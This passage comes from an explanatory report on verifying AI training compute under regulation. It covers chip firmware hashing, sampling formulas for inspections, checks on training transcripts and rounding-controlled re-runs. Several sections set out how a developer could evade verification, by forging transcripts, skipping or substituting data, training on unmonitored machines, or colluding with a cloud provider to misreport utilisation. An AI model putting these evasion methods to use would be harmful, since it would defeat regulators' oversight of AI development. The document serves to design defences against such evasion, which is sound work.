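Shavit also wants evidence from the chips themselves. Their firmware (the built-in software that controls them) would record a hash of part of the model in memory at random moments, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that explained each hash. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. The number they need is:

chips to inspect = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − share × q)

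Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, the share is the proportion of the company's chips that took part, and q is the chance that a participating chip recorded something during the inspection period. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s spreads a run of about 10^25 FLOP over a year. Shavit assumes perfect utilisation, so the run needs only 314 chips, or 0.3% of the total. If each chip makes a record every ten days on average and each inspection period lasts 30 days, q is 95%. Inspectors need to examine about 770 chips over the year for a 90% chance of finding one that took part.

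The calculation counts only records made after a run has passed the threshold, so it applies to runs that reach at least twice the threshold. Many chips already in use may lack the security features that such firmware needs.

Shavit would require every run to start from random parameters that the regulator can regenerate, so that a developer cannot report one long run as several short ones. A run reported as new but started from a partly trained model would fail the check.

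### Forged transcripts

A segment can pass a re-run even if the developer forged the record. For example, the "training" program might copy finished parameters out of a file labelled as data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking that the code has the normal structure of a training program. Compute accounting also helps, because it limits how much compute a developer could use to prepare a forgery.

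Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed further defences in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, including calculating the order of the training data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one item changes the entire order, so a developer can't easily choose data afterwards to fit the snapshots it wants.

They also found that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it hasn't seen. Each snapshot should therefore show this effect most strongly for the segment just before it. The regulator can test every segment this way with a 1% sample of the data. This test and the check on data order together add about 1.3% to the compute needed for training.

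The main experiments used a model with 124 million parameters. The memorisation test detected transcripts made by joining two different runs, and others with invented snapshots in between. It also detected when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of a segment's declared data. Developers can exaggerate a job by skipping data, so detecting this is useful for compute accounting.

If a developer trains on extra data without declaring it, the declared compute will be too low. The test can't detect this data because the regulator doesn't have it to test. But extra training changes the model more than usual between two snapshots. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more data to one segment, the change stood out, and re-running the segment confirmed the discrepancy. A developer could avoid the unusual change by leaving out as much declared data as it added. This substitution would be a serious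 problem for rules about training data, but it would hardly affect a FLOP count.

Fixing the data order in advance doesn't work for reinforcement learning when the model generates its training data during training, but this training still counts toward the legal totals.

A developer could also exaggerate how much compute it used for inference by counting nearly identical jobs several times, declaring code containing calculations that it never ran, or using predictable questions whose answers take less compute than claimed. The regulator can look for duplicates and re-run a random sample of questions, including the intermediate results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that declaring unused calculations is the hardest of these tricks to catch.

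### How many segments to check

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give the general rule behind the sampling odds quoted earlier. If a share s of the segments is false and the regulator checks k of them, then:

chance of catching at least one ≥ 1 − (1 − s)^k

If 10% of segments are false, checking 29 randomly chosen segments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. In the example, inventing 10% of the declared run would free about 8.4 × 10^23 hardware FLOP for other work.

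The 70-billion-parameter run has 937,500 steps. If the developer saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps, there would be 938 segments, and checking 29 of them would repeat about 3% of the training. This would take 256 H100s 22 days at 40% utilisation. With snapshots every 100 steps, checking 29 segments would take just over two days, but the developer would have to store ten times as many snapshots.

As with the hidden steps in the previous section, random checks are much less useful when only one segment is false. Checking 29 of the 938 segments would give only a 3% chance of finding it, so the regulator also needs the less demanding tests above, which cover every segment.

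Nguyen and colleagues tried the method on small models with at most about 500,000 parameters. Under the rule, if 10% of a run is fabricated and ten segments are checked, at most 35% of such runs should pass. In the tests, between 31% and 49% passed, depending on the type of model. In the worst group, 22 of 45 passed, 21 of them because the random draw missed the fabricated segments. In the other case, the developer had actually computed the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps, and the result was close enough to pass.

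The draws also have to stay secret until the developer has committed to the whole run. If the regulator announces them as training proceeds, the developer may notice that all the checks are over and invent the rest.

### Why honest re-runs disagree

The half-finished segment passed because the regulator has to allow for the rounding differences described earlier, which grow over many steps. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the image-recognition models needed a tolerance of 5% to 84% of the distance the model moved during a segment, and a tolerance of 84% would let a lot of false work through.

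The problem is worse if the regulator has a different type of chip, which may divide up the calculation differently. To get around this, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, have the developer calculate with more digits than the model needs and then round the results. Two chips can still round in opposite directions when a result is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, so the developer records which way it rounded and the regulator rounds the same way.

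This produced identical models on three types of NVIDIA chip, at both 23 million and 117 million parameters. The auditor can therefore compare hashes of the snapshots without allowing a tolerance. If the final hashes differ, the two sides can find the first disagreement by repeatedly halving the disputed part of the run, which would take about ten comparisons for 938 snapshots.

However, the auditor in this scheme repeats the entire training run. That might be worthwhile in a court case over a large fine, but not as a routine check. The extra digits would probably also slow a large run considerably.

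### What matching figures can still hide

Compute accounting covers only the machines that the regulator knows about and measures. A developer could do part of the training elsewhere, and the figures for the monitored cluster would still match.

The snapshots offer the same partial protection as the signed hashes described earlier. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a verifier can check that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last snapshot matches the finished model. A mismatch would show that some training was missing, but not how much, and generating synthetic data on other machines would not cause a mismatch.

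*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends finding AI chips by tracking them through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Because training can be distributed across sites, even a site with 5,000 chips might need monitoring. Shavit wants a register that records each chip's owner from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few factories can make advanced chips.

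The figures can also match because the developer and the provider have both falsified them. Suppose the chips performed 1.03 × 10^25 hardware FLOP, but the provider reports 8.4 × 10^24 and the developer leaves out an undeclared job of 1.9 × 10^24. The unexplained compute is then zero. The provider doesn't have to change its bill, because the chip-hours are the same and only the reported utilisation drops, from 50% to 41%. Every declared segment would pass a re-run because the declared run is genuine.

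To catch this, the regulator needs evidence that neither company controls. Its own power meter might reveal a difference of 18%, though not reliably given the usual errors. An employee might also report the undeclared job.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the guarantee processors described earlier take over the accounting. The processors would combine their records to prove, for example, that a model used less than a certain number of FLOP, or that no model above a threshold had ever been trained on a particular group of chips. The regulator could rely on this proof instead of the provider's figure, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal the exact total. The proof would cover only chips fitted with the processor.
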